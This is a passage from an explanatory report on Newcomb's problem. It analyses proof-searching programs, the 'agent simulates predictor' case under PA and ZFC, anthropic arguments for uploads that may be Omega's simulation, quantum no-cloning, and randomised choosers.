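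Neither program has to run the other. Barasz and colleagues note that the result also holds for FairBots that search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. The programs may be written in different programming languages, and may even use different axioms, as long as they have enough axioms in common.

They also call this game analogous to Newcomb's problem, and FairBot is easy to adapt. Let Omega fill the box if there is a proof that the chooser one-boxes, and submit this program:

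```
if there is a proof that Omega fills the box:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the program one-boxes, and the program one-boxes if it finds a proof that the box is full. The same four steps show that both happen, so the program's author gets $1,000,000.

One of Slimepriestess's commenters considered the opposite program, which takes both boxes if it finds a proof that the opaque box is full and otherwise takes only the opaque box. The commenter thought that neither Omega nor the program would find a proof, so Omega would leave the box empty and the program would take only that box. This seems right, because if Omega did find a proof of one-boxing, it would fill the box after finitely many steps. The program could check those steps from its axioms and so prove that the box is full. It would then take both boxes, and Omega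 would have proved something false.

The argument applies to any axioms that prove only true statements, so the commenter's other suggestion, that the program would get $1,000,000 if Omega had stronger axioms, doesn't work. However strong Omega's axioms are, the program only has to verify that Omega's search succeeded. It gets the million only if its own search ends too early to verify this.

### Agent simulates predictor

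The diagonal program is designed to make Omega wrong, but a program designed only to get the most money can also do badly if it can work out the prediction. Drescher proposed the problem "agent simulates predictor" in April 2010 to show this. Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) made it public, and Drescher commented there that he had distilled it from similar cases of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

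The chooser follows updateless decision theory, which recommends one-boxing in the ordinary problem. In this version, it has far more computing power than Omega.

1. Omega can't run the chooser, so it reasons about the chooser's code in general terms.
2. The chooser can run Omega, and does so. It now knows what Omega predicted.
3. The chooser therefore doesn't regard the prediction as depending on its own output. Whichever prediction it found, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both.
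4. Omega can work out steps 2 and 3 without running anything. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The chooser gets $1,000, and Omega's prediction is correct. A less powerful program with the same theory couldn't have carried out step 2, so it would have treated the prediction as depending on its output, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

Slepnev turned this into a problem about proofs. Omega searches through proofs up to a fixed length for one that settles what the chooser does, and fills the box if it finds a proof that the chooser one-boxes. The chooser can search through much longer proofs, so it can reproduce Omega's whole search. But Omega has an axiom the chooser lacks, which states that the chooser's axioms are consistent.

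If Omega finds no proof, it can leave the box empty. One commenter called the problem underspecified because it didn't cover this case. Another thought it contradictory for Omega to foresee the two-boxing while the chooser treats the prediction as the same whatever it does, but these assumptions are about different things. Omega's prediction depends on the chooser's code, while the chooser calculates what each act would pay given one particular result of Omega's calculation.

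### Two proofs, with the axioms swapped

The next two cases separate computing power from strength of axioms, using two standard systems. One is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Code and runs can be written as numbers, so PA can also prove statements about programs. If a run stops, PA can prove what it outputs, because writing out the steps amounts to a proof.

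ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation for mathematics. It proves everything that PA proves about numbers. It also proves that PA is sound, meaning that PA's theorems about numbers are true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't even prove its own consistency, and it can't prove ZFC's either.

Both cases rely on a lemma. Let A be a program that outputs either "one box" or "both boxes", and suppose that ZFC can prove a limit on how long A runs. Then ZFC proves this statement:

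A outputs "one box" if and only if PA proves that A outputs "one box".

If PA proves that A outputs "one box", then A does output it, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if A outputs "one box", its run has finitely many steps, and a proof in PA can list them. The proof of the lemma is short even if A's run is extremely long, because it doesn't list the run's steps.

The chooser uses the best-to-worst proof search from the five-and-ten problem, starting with $1,001,000. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes both boxes. Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the chooser one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty.

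First, let the chooser search through ZFC proofs up to some large length N, while Omega searches through PA proofs of any length.

1. The chooser's search has a fixed limit, so the lemma applies. ZFC proves that the chooser one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. ZFC therefore proves that if the chooser one-boxes, Omega finds a proof of this and fills the box, so the payoff is $1,000,000. This proof is shorter than N if N is large enough.
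3. The chooser finds no proof that an act leads to $1,001,000. It would act on such a proof, and the payoff would turn out to be something else. ZFC could verify that payoff too and would contradict itself.
4. For the same reason, it finds no proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000,000. It does find the proof in step 2, so it takes one box.
5. This was a finite run, so PA can write it out. Omega finds the resulting proof and fills the box.

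The chooser gets $1,000,000. Now swap the systems. Omega searches through ZFC proofs up to length N, and the chooser searches through PA proofs of any length. (This chooser is an idealisation. To know that no proof exists, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions about ordinary programs.)

1. Omega's search is finite, so PA proves what Omega does, whatever that is.
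2. If Omega fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The chooser finds this proof and takes both.
3. If Omega leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. PA is sound, so it gives the chooser no proof to act on that promises a better outcome. The chooser takes both again.
4. ZFC knows that PA is sound, so it can prove steps 1 to 3. The chooser therefore takes both boxes whatever Omega does, and ZFC proves this too.
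5. The whole proof is short, because it runs neither program. Omega finds it and leaves the box empty.

| Chooser | Omega | Chooser's act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, proofs of any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

Omega predicts correctly both times. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, proves both results without limiting the length of proofs. ZFC with a halting oracle replaces the bounded search. The other side uses a more powerful oracle and PA, with every true statement that some finitely checkable condition holds for all numbers added as an axiom. The results therefore don't depend on the particular choice of N.

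### Does extra computing power hurt?

Slepnev introduces the problem as one where agents with a lot of computing power sometimes do worse than agents with limited resources. The second case fits this description, but the chooser does worse because of how it uses its power. If it ran on the same hardware and returned "one box" without looking for any proofs, Omega would easily prove that it takes one box and would fill the box. A chooser could even run Omega first, ignore the result and take one box.

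One commenter asked what would happen if the chooser proved that using any proof longer than N leaves it with only $1,000. It would then have a reason to disregard long proofs. But Slepnev's chooser has no rule for disregarding something it has proved, so it can't use this discovery.

Another commenter says the chooser should take one box even when it fully expects that box to be empty. A chooser that has calculated that the box is empty would give up $1,000 by doing this. But if Omega can prove that the chooser would take one box even then, it fills the box, and the calculation never shows an empty box. A program that has computed Omega's prediction is in the same position as one that can see into both boxes, and the case for one-boxing is the same.

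### Choosing a policy before looking

A program can one-box here by choosing its policy before it works out what Omega predicted. Abram Demski takes this approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which appears in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collection. The program uses a small part of its computing time to choose a policy, then the rest to carry it out. The policy fixes what to do for each result the later computation might produce.

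At the early stage, the program knows Omega's rule but not Omega's prediction, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on the policy. The policy "one-box whatever I later compute" is easy to prove things about and earns $1,000,000, while "take both boxes whatever I later compute" earns $1,000. Omega can't prove what the diagonal policy will choose, so that policy earns $0 if Omega leaves the box empty without a proof. The program picks the one-boxing policy and follows it even if it later runs Omega.

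The updateless theory is meant to make a program choose as if it had not yet received its input. But in this problem the program calculates the prediction rather than receiving it as input, so ignoring the input doesn't help. The program also has to ignore some of its conclusions.

The difficulty is deciding when to choose. A program that stops thinking too early may misunderstand the problem and commit to a bad policy, but one that thinks for too long will work out Omega's prediction before it chooses. In Newcomb's problem the program has plenty of time between these two points, because the argument for one-boxing is short and Omega's search may be very long. A program that doesn't know what problems it will face can't assume it will have that much time.

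*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* also points out that when two updateless programs play against each other, neither has an obvious way to predict the other or a reason to trust it. Most accounts of how players settle on an outcome let them learn by repeating the game, in reality or in imagination, and these accounts usually lead to equilibria that permit only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This difficulty matters less for Newcomb's problem, where Omega follows a known rule rather than choosing its own policy.

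The program may also be able to treat Omega's prediction as unsettled after computing it. Under FDT, the program supposes that its function has a different output, which is mathematically false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, wonders why FDT doesn't use the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead. This isn't mathematically false, since there are possible agents who choose A. If the program supposes that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes here, it should also suppose that Omega would have proved this. But it would then have to set aside its calculation of what Omega actually did.

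### Is the problem unfair?

A commenter on Slepnev's post considers the problem ill-posed. In the commenter's scheme, a decision theory takes a description of the world and produces a strategy, and the world then responds to that strategy. Omega is part of the world, so it may examine only the strategy, not the theory that produced it. The Omega in Drescher's problem breaks this rule because it reasons about how the chooser reasons.

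But Omega still pays for the choice, whatever the reasoning behind it, and the losing chooser does take both boxes. The payoff depends on more than behaviour only for programs that one-box when Omega can't prove that they will. They get nothing, while a simpler program that makes the same choice gets $1,000,000. This could be unfair to those programs, but not to the chooser in the second case.

Another complaint is that the chooser shouldn't give up $1,000 because of a prediction it has no proven reason to trust. When Omega uses ZFC and the chooser uses PA, Omega can prove that the chooser's axioms are sound, but the chooser can't prove that Omega's are even consistent. If they were inconsistent, they would prove every statement, including false ones about what the chooser will do. On this view, the chooser is right to take both boxes, and the problem shows only that it knew too little about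 Omega.

Giving each side an axiom that the other's system is consistent wouldn't fix this. A commenter on Slepnev's post notes that both systems would then be inconsistent, because each could prove its own consistency by way of the other's, and Gödel's theorem allows that only for inconsistent systems. The commenter adds that if neither side has such an axiom, Omega can't find a proof of what the chooser will do. So one side must have the advantage in a problem of this kind.

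This objection is better than the complaint about strategies, because the chooser in the first case succeeds by proving that Omega will predict its act correctly. The objection weakens the conclusion that computing power alone is to blame, but it doesn't fully justify two-boxing. In the ordinary problem, the chooser has good evidence that Omega is seldom wrong, and nobody asks for a proof that Omega's axioms are consistent. A chooser in PA could have the same evidence, and a policy based on it would earn $1,000,000. The algorithm doesn't use this evidence because it acts only on proofs.

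### What an author would submit

The author doesn't need to settle which of these readings is right. Both orders of axioms give the same result for this program:

```
return "one box"
```

PA and ZFC both prove what it does in very few steps, so Omega fills the box either way.

A programmer who needs a more capable program should make it return "one box" in Newcomb's problem before it tries to predict Omega. The program can still use its computing power freely on problems where nobody's prediction depends on what it does with the results. If the program has to find the argument for one-boxing itself, strong axioms help more than a long search, since the chooser in the first case succeeds with a limited search and a proof that Omega can be trusted.

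A program that searches for proofs can also take too long if Omega predicts by running it for at most N steps. Omega's code has to specify N, which takes about log₂ N bits if N has no shorter description. Any proof about the game has to describe Omega's code, so the proof is at least that long. A program that tries every string of bits in order of length goes through about N strings before it reaches the proof, and by then Omega has stopped running it. If N has a very short description, such as a tower of exponents, the program may find the proof in time. The programmer can avoid the risk by doing the search before submission and submitting only the answer.

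## Uploaded people and the chance of being Omega's simulation

An uploaded person is a running program whose code comes from a brain scan, and whose way of making decisions comes from that person's upbringing and experience. She can't submit a one-line program in her place, and if she first hears of Omega after it has filled the boxes, it is too late to rewrite herself. So far she is like any other unprepared program, and CDT recommends taking both boxes while FDT recommends taking one. But she and the copy that Omega runs to predict her choice may both be conscious. When she sees the boxes, she may be unable to tell which of the two she is, and this can change CDT's recommendation.

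### A causal reason to take one box

Aaronson made this argument on his blog in 2005, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made it independently:

1. Omega predicts the choice by running a copy of the chooser in a copy of the room.
2. The copy has the chooser's memories and sees the same two boxes, so it can't tell that it is the copy.
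3. The original has the same thoughts and experiences, so it can't rule out being the copy either.
4. If the chooser is the copy, Omega hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and taking one box causes it to put the million there.
5. If the chooser is the original, taking one box costs $1,000.

The chooser may be Omega's simulation rather than the original. The two-boxers' claim that the million is already either in the box or not is true only for the original. Omega fills the box after the simulation chooses, so the simulation's choice can affect the contents without backward causation.

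Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) says he thought of it around 2002. Lewis had come close to the idea in 1979, when he described predicting a choice by making a replica of the chooser and watching what the replica does. Neal points out that Lewis showed no sign of noticing that the chooser might then be the replica.

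Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would always advise taking both. Neal answers that if the chooser is the copy, the friend may not really be there, and that a friend who understands the situation will advise taking one box. This reply works if the friend is as uncertain as the chooser. A friend who knew he was outside any simulation would also know he was talking to the original, and should still advise taking both.

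One of Aaronson's readers joked that he would take one box as the simulation, so that the real him could take both. Aaronson replied that the real person will do whatever the simulated one does. The reader's plan would work only if he could tell the real room from Omega's copy, as the program that looks for signs of Omega's laboratory tries to do.

### The sums at equal odds

In his 2026 paper, Neal works out what this argument is worth. He assumes that the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and that she wants the original to get as much money as possible in either case. There are four possible states, depending on which one she is and what the other one does. The original receives:

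| | She is the original, copy takes one | She is the original, copy takes both | She is the copy, original takes one | She is the copy, original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every state. CDT therefore has to weigh the states by their probabilities, which is easy because the gain from one-boxing depends only on whether she is the original or the copy:

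U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT now recommends one-boxing, and Omega's accuracy makes no difference to the result.

For EDT, let R be the probability that the other one makes the same choice as she does. Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R) / 2

V(both boxes) = 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R) / 2

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 999,000 × R

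At R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $950,050 and two-boxing has one of $50,950. One-boxing is better at every R above zero, whereas in the original problem it is better only when R is above 0.5005.

As R approaches 1, the advantage EDT assigns to one-boxing approaches twice what CDT assigns. Neal explains that CDT counts only the effects of the chooser's own act, while EDT also counts what that act indicates about the other chooser. If both take one box rather than two, the original gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. At R = 0.5, the chooser's act is no evidence about the other's, and both theories give an advantage of $499,500.

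### How small a chance is enough

The odds needn't be equal. Let c be the chooser's probability of being the copy. CDT recommends one-boxing when

c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which simplifies to c > 1/1,001. Below one chance in 1,001, CDT switches to two-boxing. The threshold is low because the copy controls a million dollars and the original only a thousand. If the opaque box could hold no more than $10,000, c would have to be above 1/11.

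The margin is much smaller in Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, where an automaton tries to collect as many puppies as it can. Box B holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if it expects the automaton to open both. Opening only A loses the automaton one puppy if it is the original and gains the original two if it is the copy. If c is the chance that it is the copy, CDT therefore recommends opening only A when 2c > 1 − c, or c > 1/3. At equal odds, opening only A still gains half a puppy on average.

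In the essay, the automaton and its simulation both open only A because neither can know which one it is, and the simulation has to allow for the possibility that nobody has filled the boxes yet. The essay doesn't calculate the odds of being the simulation, but the choice depends on them. Under CDT, an automaton that thought it had only one chance in ten of being the simulation would open both boxes.

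### What the copy wants

Omega will presumably switch the copy off once the copy has chosen, so the copy will never spend the money. Neal considers a chooser who cares what the original receives only if she is the original. Nothing she does as the copy matters to her, so she can ignore the possibility of being the copy, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy has nearly the same thoughts as the original and never knows it's a copy. He adds that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so people who cared only about their present selves would have no reason to care about their own futures. This second point is weaker, because my future self will develop out of me, while the original doesn't develop out of the copy.

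However, CDT can recommend one-boxing even if the copy cares only slightly about the original's money. Suppose the copy values a dollar for the original at a fraction w of what the original would. If the chooser is equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing is better when w × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so w only has to be above 0.001. Neal's 2006 paper also mentions a chooser who had always planned to give the money to charity, and whose copy wants the charity to have it just as much as she does.

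When asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box, Aaronson answered that it doesn't matter, because knowing that you may be the simulation should affect your behaviour but not your goal, which is still to earn money for the real person. He noticed that this conflicts with a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Austin Powers threatens to punish a replica of Dr. Evil unless it surrenders. The threat gives Dr. Evil a reason to surrender only if he cares what happens to him should he be the replica. Aaronson suggested that the cases differ because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify separate goals for the simulation. The simulation might get the same reward as the real person or the opposite one, so it makes sense to use the only payoffs we are given.

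That is a reasonable reading of the puzzle, but an actual upload may have goals that the puzzle leaves out. If she wants to go on existing, and the copy's existence ends with its choice, she has a reason to delay choosing. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson objects to the irreversible destruction of knowledge and perspectives, so he would treat deleting the last copy of an emulated brain as murder, but deleting one of several copies as at worst like damage to property. By this standard Omega does little harm in deleting the copy, since the original is about to have the same thoughts, though this might not reassure an upload who thinks she may be the copy.

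### Whether the copy is conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that being conscious depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects this might think a detailed simulation of a person is a "zombie", which behaves like the person but has no experiences. A chooser who knows she is conscious would then know she isn't the simulation. Neal thinks she should treat a prediction made by such a simulation like one based on statistical categories, and take both boxes.

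An upload can hardly object, as a biological person can, that Omega's copy of her may not be conscious, because she and the copy are the same program running on the same sort of machine. If the program has no experiences on Omega's computer, it is hard to see why it would have any on hers. An upload who is sure she is conscious therefore has good reason to think the copy is too.

CDT may not require a conscious chooser. It requires one that assigns some probability to being the copy, which a program without experiences could do. Constructor Theory's automaton reasons this way, and the essay doesn't suggest that it feels anything.

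### One chooser or two

Neal counts the original and the copy as two choosers in his calculations, but he leaves open whether a program and its exact duplicate are two conscious beings or one. If they are two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors may also produce two. If they are one, a barely perceptible difference in some colours, with a tiny chance of affecting behaviour, might be enough to make them two. Neal asks whether the answer matters.

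One-boxing is better whether the two runs are one chooser or two, but the gain differs. If they are one chooser, her decision causes both the prediction and the taking of the boxes, and one-boxing gains her $999,000, as it does for the author of a submitted program. If they are two, each gains $499,500 by one-boxing. If we count the error-checking computer as two choosers in addition to the copy, the chance of being the copy is one in three, still far above the one-boxing threshold of 1 in 1,001.

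Counting copies matters when the chooser isn't sure that a copy exists. Aaronson's 2013 essay adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while a patient lies unconscious in a white room. If the coin lands tails, the experimenter wakes the patient. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of the patient and wakes each in an identical white room. A patient who wakes up might give heads a chance of one half, because the coin is fair, or odds of a thousand to one in favour, because heads produces a thousand times as many patients.

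Most people prefer one half. Now suppose that on heads, 999 of the rooms are blue and only one is white. A patient who starts from one half and wakes in a white room must, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability of heads to 1/1,001, since heads would probably have meant a blue room. A patient who starts at a thousand to one in favor of heads ends up at even odds in the white room. Bostrom points out that one can't consistently answer one half to both versions.

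For an upload, let s be the probability that Omega runs a copy of her, and suppose that otherwise it uses a default rule that has nothing to do with her. There are two ways to calculate c:

| Way of counting | Chance of being the copy | CDT one-boxes when |
|---|---|---|
| weigh each possibility by the number of runs | s / (1 + s) | s > 1/1,000 |
| keep s as it is and divide it between the two runs | s / 2 | s > 2/1,001 |

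An author choosing a policy beforehand would gain $999,000 by one-boxing if Omega runs a copy and lose $1,000 if it doesn't, so the author should choose one-boxing when s, the chance that Omega runs a copy, is above 1/1,000. Only the first way of counting makes CDT agree exactly with the best policy chosen beforehand.

The first way corresponds to the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third. Neal agrees, arguing that no two awakenings are exactly alike. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, for example. So tails gives two chances for someone to have exactly Beauty's current experiences, while heads gives one.

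This reason fails for a perfect digital copy. The upload's two runs are alike in every detail, including the fly, so the second run doesn't make it any more likely that someone has her present experiences. Neal considers exactly identical awakenings arguably impossible for a human, but they are easy to arrange for a program in artificial surroundings. An upload who follows his rule and then divides the probability evenly arrives at the second way of counting. At these stakes, the two ways disagree only when s is between about 0.001 and 0.002.

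*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* looks for reasonable beliefs of this kind that make CDT recommend the policy that was best in advance, in Newcomb-like problems in general. Some of its approaches treat the world as running simulations of the chooser, while another, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", doesn't use simulations. For each approach, the paper proves that under certain conditions the policies CDT recommends include the ones that were best in advance. This doesn't rule out CDT also permitting worse policies.

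### Does Omega need a copy?

Aaronson argues that Omega can predict reliably only by simulating the chooser. A chooser could decide by anything, for example by taking one box if the total number of letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" is odd. To be reliable, Omega must be able to foresee any memory or passing thought that might affect the choice. Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", by analogy with complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. Anything that can predict your choice of boxes can predict everything else about you, and Aaronson counts such a predictor as another copy of you.

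A commenter named Wolfgang objected that Omega has to predict only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Another commenter doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a decision on any part of their experience they choose. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that Omega has to predict the choice and anything that might affect it, and that it must create another instance of the chooser at least at the moment of choosing.

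Even this claim is too strong for many choosers. A complete problem in complexity theory can have many easy cases, and so can predicting a person's choice. Some people could make their choice depend on an obscure memory, but someone who has firmly believed in one-boxing for years probably won't. Wolfgang also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega would only need to check whether the chooser accepted it. Omega would then not run a copy, and the solution's followers would lose their causal reason to take one box.

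Constructor Theory reaches a conclusion like Aaronson's for people who create new knowledge while choosing. Omega must first run a simulation that creates this knowledge. The simulation's choice is unpredictable, but once it has chosen, Omega knows what the person will do. The argument doesn't apply to people who only repeat a conclusion they reached before facing the boxes, because that knowledge already exists and Omega might find it in their memories without running a simulation.

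Crude methods can predict some human choices fairly well. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order and guessed each next key from patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time. In a brain-scanning experiment that he discusses, Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons people would press four or more seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. If Omega did as well in Newcomb's problem without running anything like a copy of the chooser, EDT would still recommend one-boxing. CDT would recommend two-boxing, as Neal does when predictions are based on categories. In 2006 he challenged anyone who doubted that near-perfect prediction requires a simulation to suggest another method that doesn't involve backward causation.

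Omega might be able to predict an upload without simulating her, because it has her code and can look for a proof of what she will choose. A proof that lists every step of her run contains everything a simulation would compute, and a functionalist might say that writing it out creates a copy of her. A short proof contains much less. If a few lines establish that she one-boxes whatever else she thinks about, Omega can prove it without anyone having her thoughts. Nobody knows whether proofs this short exist for anything as complicated as a human mind. If her mind is computationally irreducible, any general method for predicting it must compute something close to its successive states, which would support Aaronson's view that Omega has to simulate her to predict her.

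A rough model is a harder case. It might have enough of her mind to wonder whether it is a copy, but lack most of her memories. If she could check that her memories were complete, she would have evidence that she was the original. But the model might also wrongly report that its memories were complete.

An upload who follows CDT therefore has to estimate the chance that Omega used a copy. If she is 99% sure that Omega used another method, s is 0.01, and she should still take one box. If she knows that it used a short proof, c is zero and CDT recommends both boxes. Getting a better answer out of CDT isn't evidence for beliefs like those of Generalised Generalised Thirding, so she would need some other reason to adopt them. Omega can foresee this reasoning, so its short proof will show that she two-boxes, and she will get $1,000. FDT still recommends one box, because a proof about her code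 depends on the code's output just as much as a simulation does.

### Brains that Omega may be unable to copy

Omega can copy an upload exactly, but perhaps not a biological brain. In classical physics, it could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing the person. Quantum mechanics rules this out through the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

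The proof is short. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities of finding 0 or 1 on measurement. Two copies of this qubit would have the joint state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

Quantum systems change linearly, so a machine that correctly copies 0 and 1 turns the qubit and a blank one into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

The two results match only if α or β is zero, meaning the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. Digital computers store their data as ordinary zeros and ones, so the theorem doesn't stop Omega from copying an upload. Quantum teleportation destroys the original state, as Aaronson explains, so it doesn't get round the theorem. Omega could in principle move a person's exact quantum state to its laboratory, but couldn't also leave that state in front of the boxes.

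The theorem protects a person's choice from prediction only if the choice depends on such details. Neal guesses that a good enough scan could produce a conscious being very like the person, but that for some people this copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. These people's decisions might depend on exactly how strongly or quickly they react to a thought.

Aaronson describes how a tiny cause could have such an effect. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near one of a neuron's sodium channels. The channel opens and the neuron fires, setting off other neurons. Neuroscientists model the opening of these channels as random, but they don't know how much of the randomness comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat. Aaronson's argument requires only that the brain amplify small quantum effects, and he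 doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer.

Quantum randomness alone wouldn't give people the freedom that interests him, because physicists can calculate its probabilities exactly, and an Omega that knew the probability of each choice would still know a great deal. He looks instead for "Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which can't be expressed as probabilities that everyone agrees on. He thinks that in physics it could come only from the initial state of the universe. He defines a "freebit" as a qubit that even the most complete physical description leaves uncertain in this way. Its history must lead back to the early universe without passing through any large-scale object that Omega could have measured harmlessly. A photon from an ordinary laser doesn't qualify, because Omega could measure the laser.

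Photons of the cosmic microwave background might carry freebits, but Aaronson raises two difficulties. The photons started travelling freely about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so something would have had to preserve the freebits until then. And people deep in a mine, where the radiation can't reach them, would seem to lose their freedom while they were there.

He claims only that this picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it. It would be refuted if every qubit on Earth were found to trace back to something measurable, or if a machine predicted people as well as one can predict a computer with a random-number generator. He also warns that the paradoxes of copying people are not evidence that copying is impossible.

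If freebits affect a person's choice, Omega can't predict it reliably or even give it an accurate probability. The causal reason for one-boxing also disappears, because Omega has no exact copy that the person might turn out to be. A person who uploaded would lose this protection. The scan might miss the freebits and produce a slightly different person, but she would run on a digital computer, so Omega could copy her any number of times.

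## Programs that choose at random

An upload, or any other program, can try to become less predictable by tossing a coin. Its code sets the probability p that it one-boxes, and random bits settle each choice. Patrick Cruce liked this plan because the coin might make Omega wrong, even if it didn't maximise the payout. The source of the bits determines whether the coin can do that, and any gain for the program's author depends on what Omega does when it can't foresee the choice.

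### Which random choices Omega can foresee

Most programs that need random numbers calculate them. A pseudorandom generator starts from a number, the seed, and applies a fixed rule again and again to get results with no obvious pattern. Here is a toy version:

```
x = 7
repeat 3 times:
    x = remainder of 5 * x + 3 after division by 16
if x is less than 8:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
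```

The value of x goes from 7 to 6, then 1, then 8, so this program takes both boxes every time it runs. The sixteen possible seeds lead to sixteen different results, half of them below 8, so someone who didn't know the seed would give one-boxing a probability of one half. But Omega has the code, which includes the seed, so it leaves the box empty. If the author picks the seed at random before submitting the program, Omega is still right every time, and the expected payoff is $500,500, the average of $1,000,000 and $1,000.

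Good random number generators use seeds too long to guess, but the length doesn't matter if Omega can read the seed. If the program gets its seed after Omega has filled the boxes, however, Omega can predict the choice only as well as it can predict the seed. If the seed is the time in whole seconds and Omega knows roughly when the program will start, Omega has only a few possible seeds to check.

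Physical sources of random bits include electrical noise and radioactive decay. To keep the bits from Omega, the program must sample the source after the prediction. If the programmer tosses a coin before the prediction and writes the result into the code, Omega can read it. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested using astronomical data from outside the solar system, collected as late as possible. Light that reaches the telescope an hour after the prediction was still an hour's travel away when Omega made it, and no signal could have brought the data sooner, so Omega would have to predict the star's light.

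Neal points out that an Omega that simulates a person's surroundings might also accurately simulate the flip of an ordinary coin. Arbital's entry *Newcomb's Problem* suggests assuming that Omega can predict coin flips.

Suppose it can't, and the coin is fair. Let g be the probability that Omega predicts one-boxing, by whatever method. The coin lands independently of the prediction, so Omega is right with probability

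g × ½ + (1 − g) × ½ = ½

If a program one-boxes with probability p and Omega predicts one-boxing with probability g, Omega's accuracy is g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p). However well Omega understands the code, its accuracy can't exceed p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. It reaches this maximum by always predicting the more likely act.

A choice can also seem random because the chooser hasn't done a calculation yet. In Neal's example, a person decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know whether the total is even until they add up the digits, but Omega can add them up too. A reader of Aaronson's blog proposed taking both boxes if the third digit of the exponent of the fiftieth Mersenne prime is even. (A Mersenne prime is a prime that is one less than a power of two.) Another reader replied that this doesn't make the chooser hard to predict.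 If the chooser can find the digit before choosing, Omega can find it by the same calculation, provided it knows which calculation the chooser will use.

If a program calculates its "random" choice, Omega can predict the choice by doing the same calculation, unless that takes longer than Omega has, as with a time-lock puzzle. A probability of one half describes only the chooser's uncertainty about the result, which Omega may already know. To limit what Omega can predict, the program needs physical random bits that it samples after the prediction. Omega may then know the probability p with which the program makes a choice, but it can't know the choice itself when it predicts. In the rest of this report, "random bits" means bits of this kind.

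### What Omega does with a probability

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem covers two predictions, one-boxing and two-boxing. It doesn't cover a program that Omega correctly expects to one-box with probability 0.7, so the problem is incomplete for randomised programs until someone adds a rule. Let g(p) be the probability that Omega fills the box for a program that one-boxes with probability p. How the bits fall can't affect the contents, so the expected payoff is

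1,000,000 × g(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

Under Nozick's rule, Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. If a program takes only that box with probability p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1, its expected payoff is 1,000 × (1 − p), which is less than it would get by always taking both boxes. The best p is 1, which means always taking only the opaque box.

Aaronson's rule is that Omega fills the box with the same probability p. In Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the payoff has three parts, for a full box taken alone, a full box taken with the $1,000, and an empty box taken with the $1,000:

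1,000,000 × p² + 1,001,000 × p(1 − p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)²

This simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which rises steadily with p, so the best p is again 1. Aaronson concludes that randomness doesn't fundamentally change the problem.

An Omega that predicted every coin flip would give the same expected payoff as Aaronson's rule. With probability p, the program would one-box and get $1,000,000. Otherwise it would take both boxes and get $1,000. Aaronson's rule therefore gives the program's author the same incentives as Arbital's assumption that Omega can predict coin flips, without requiring Omega to predict any.

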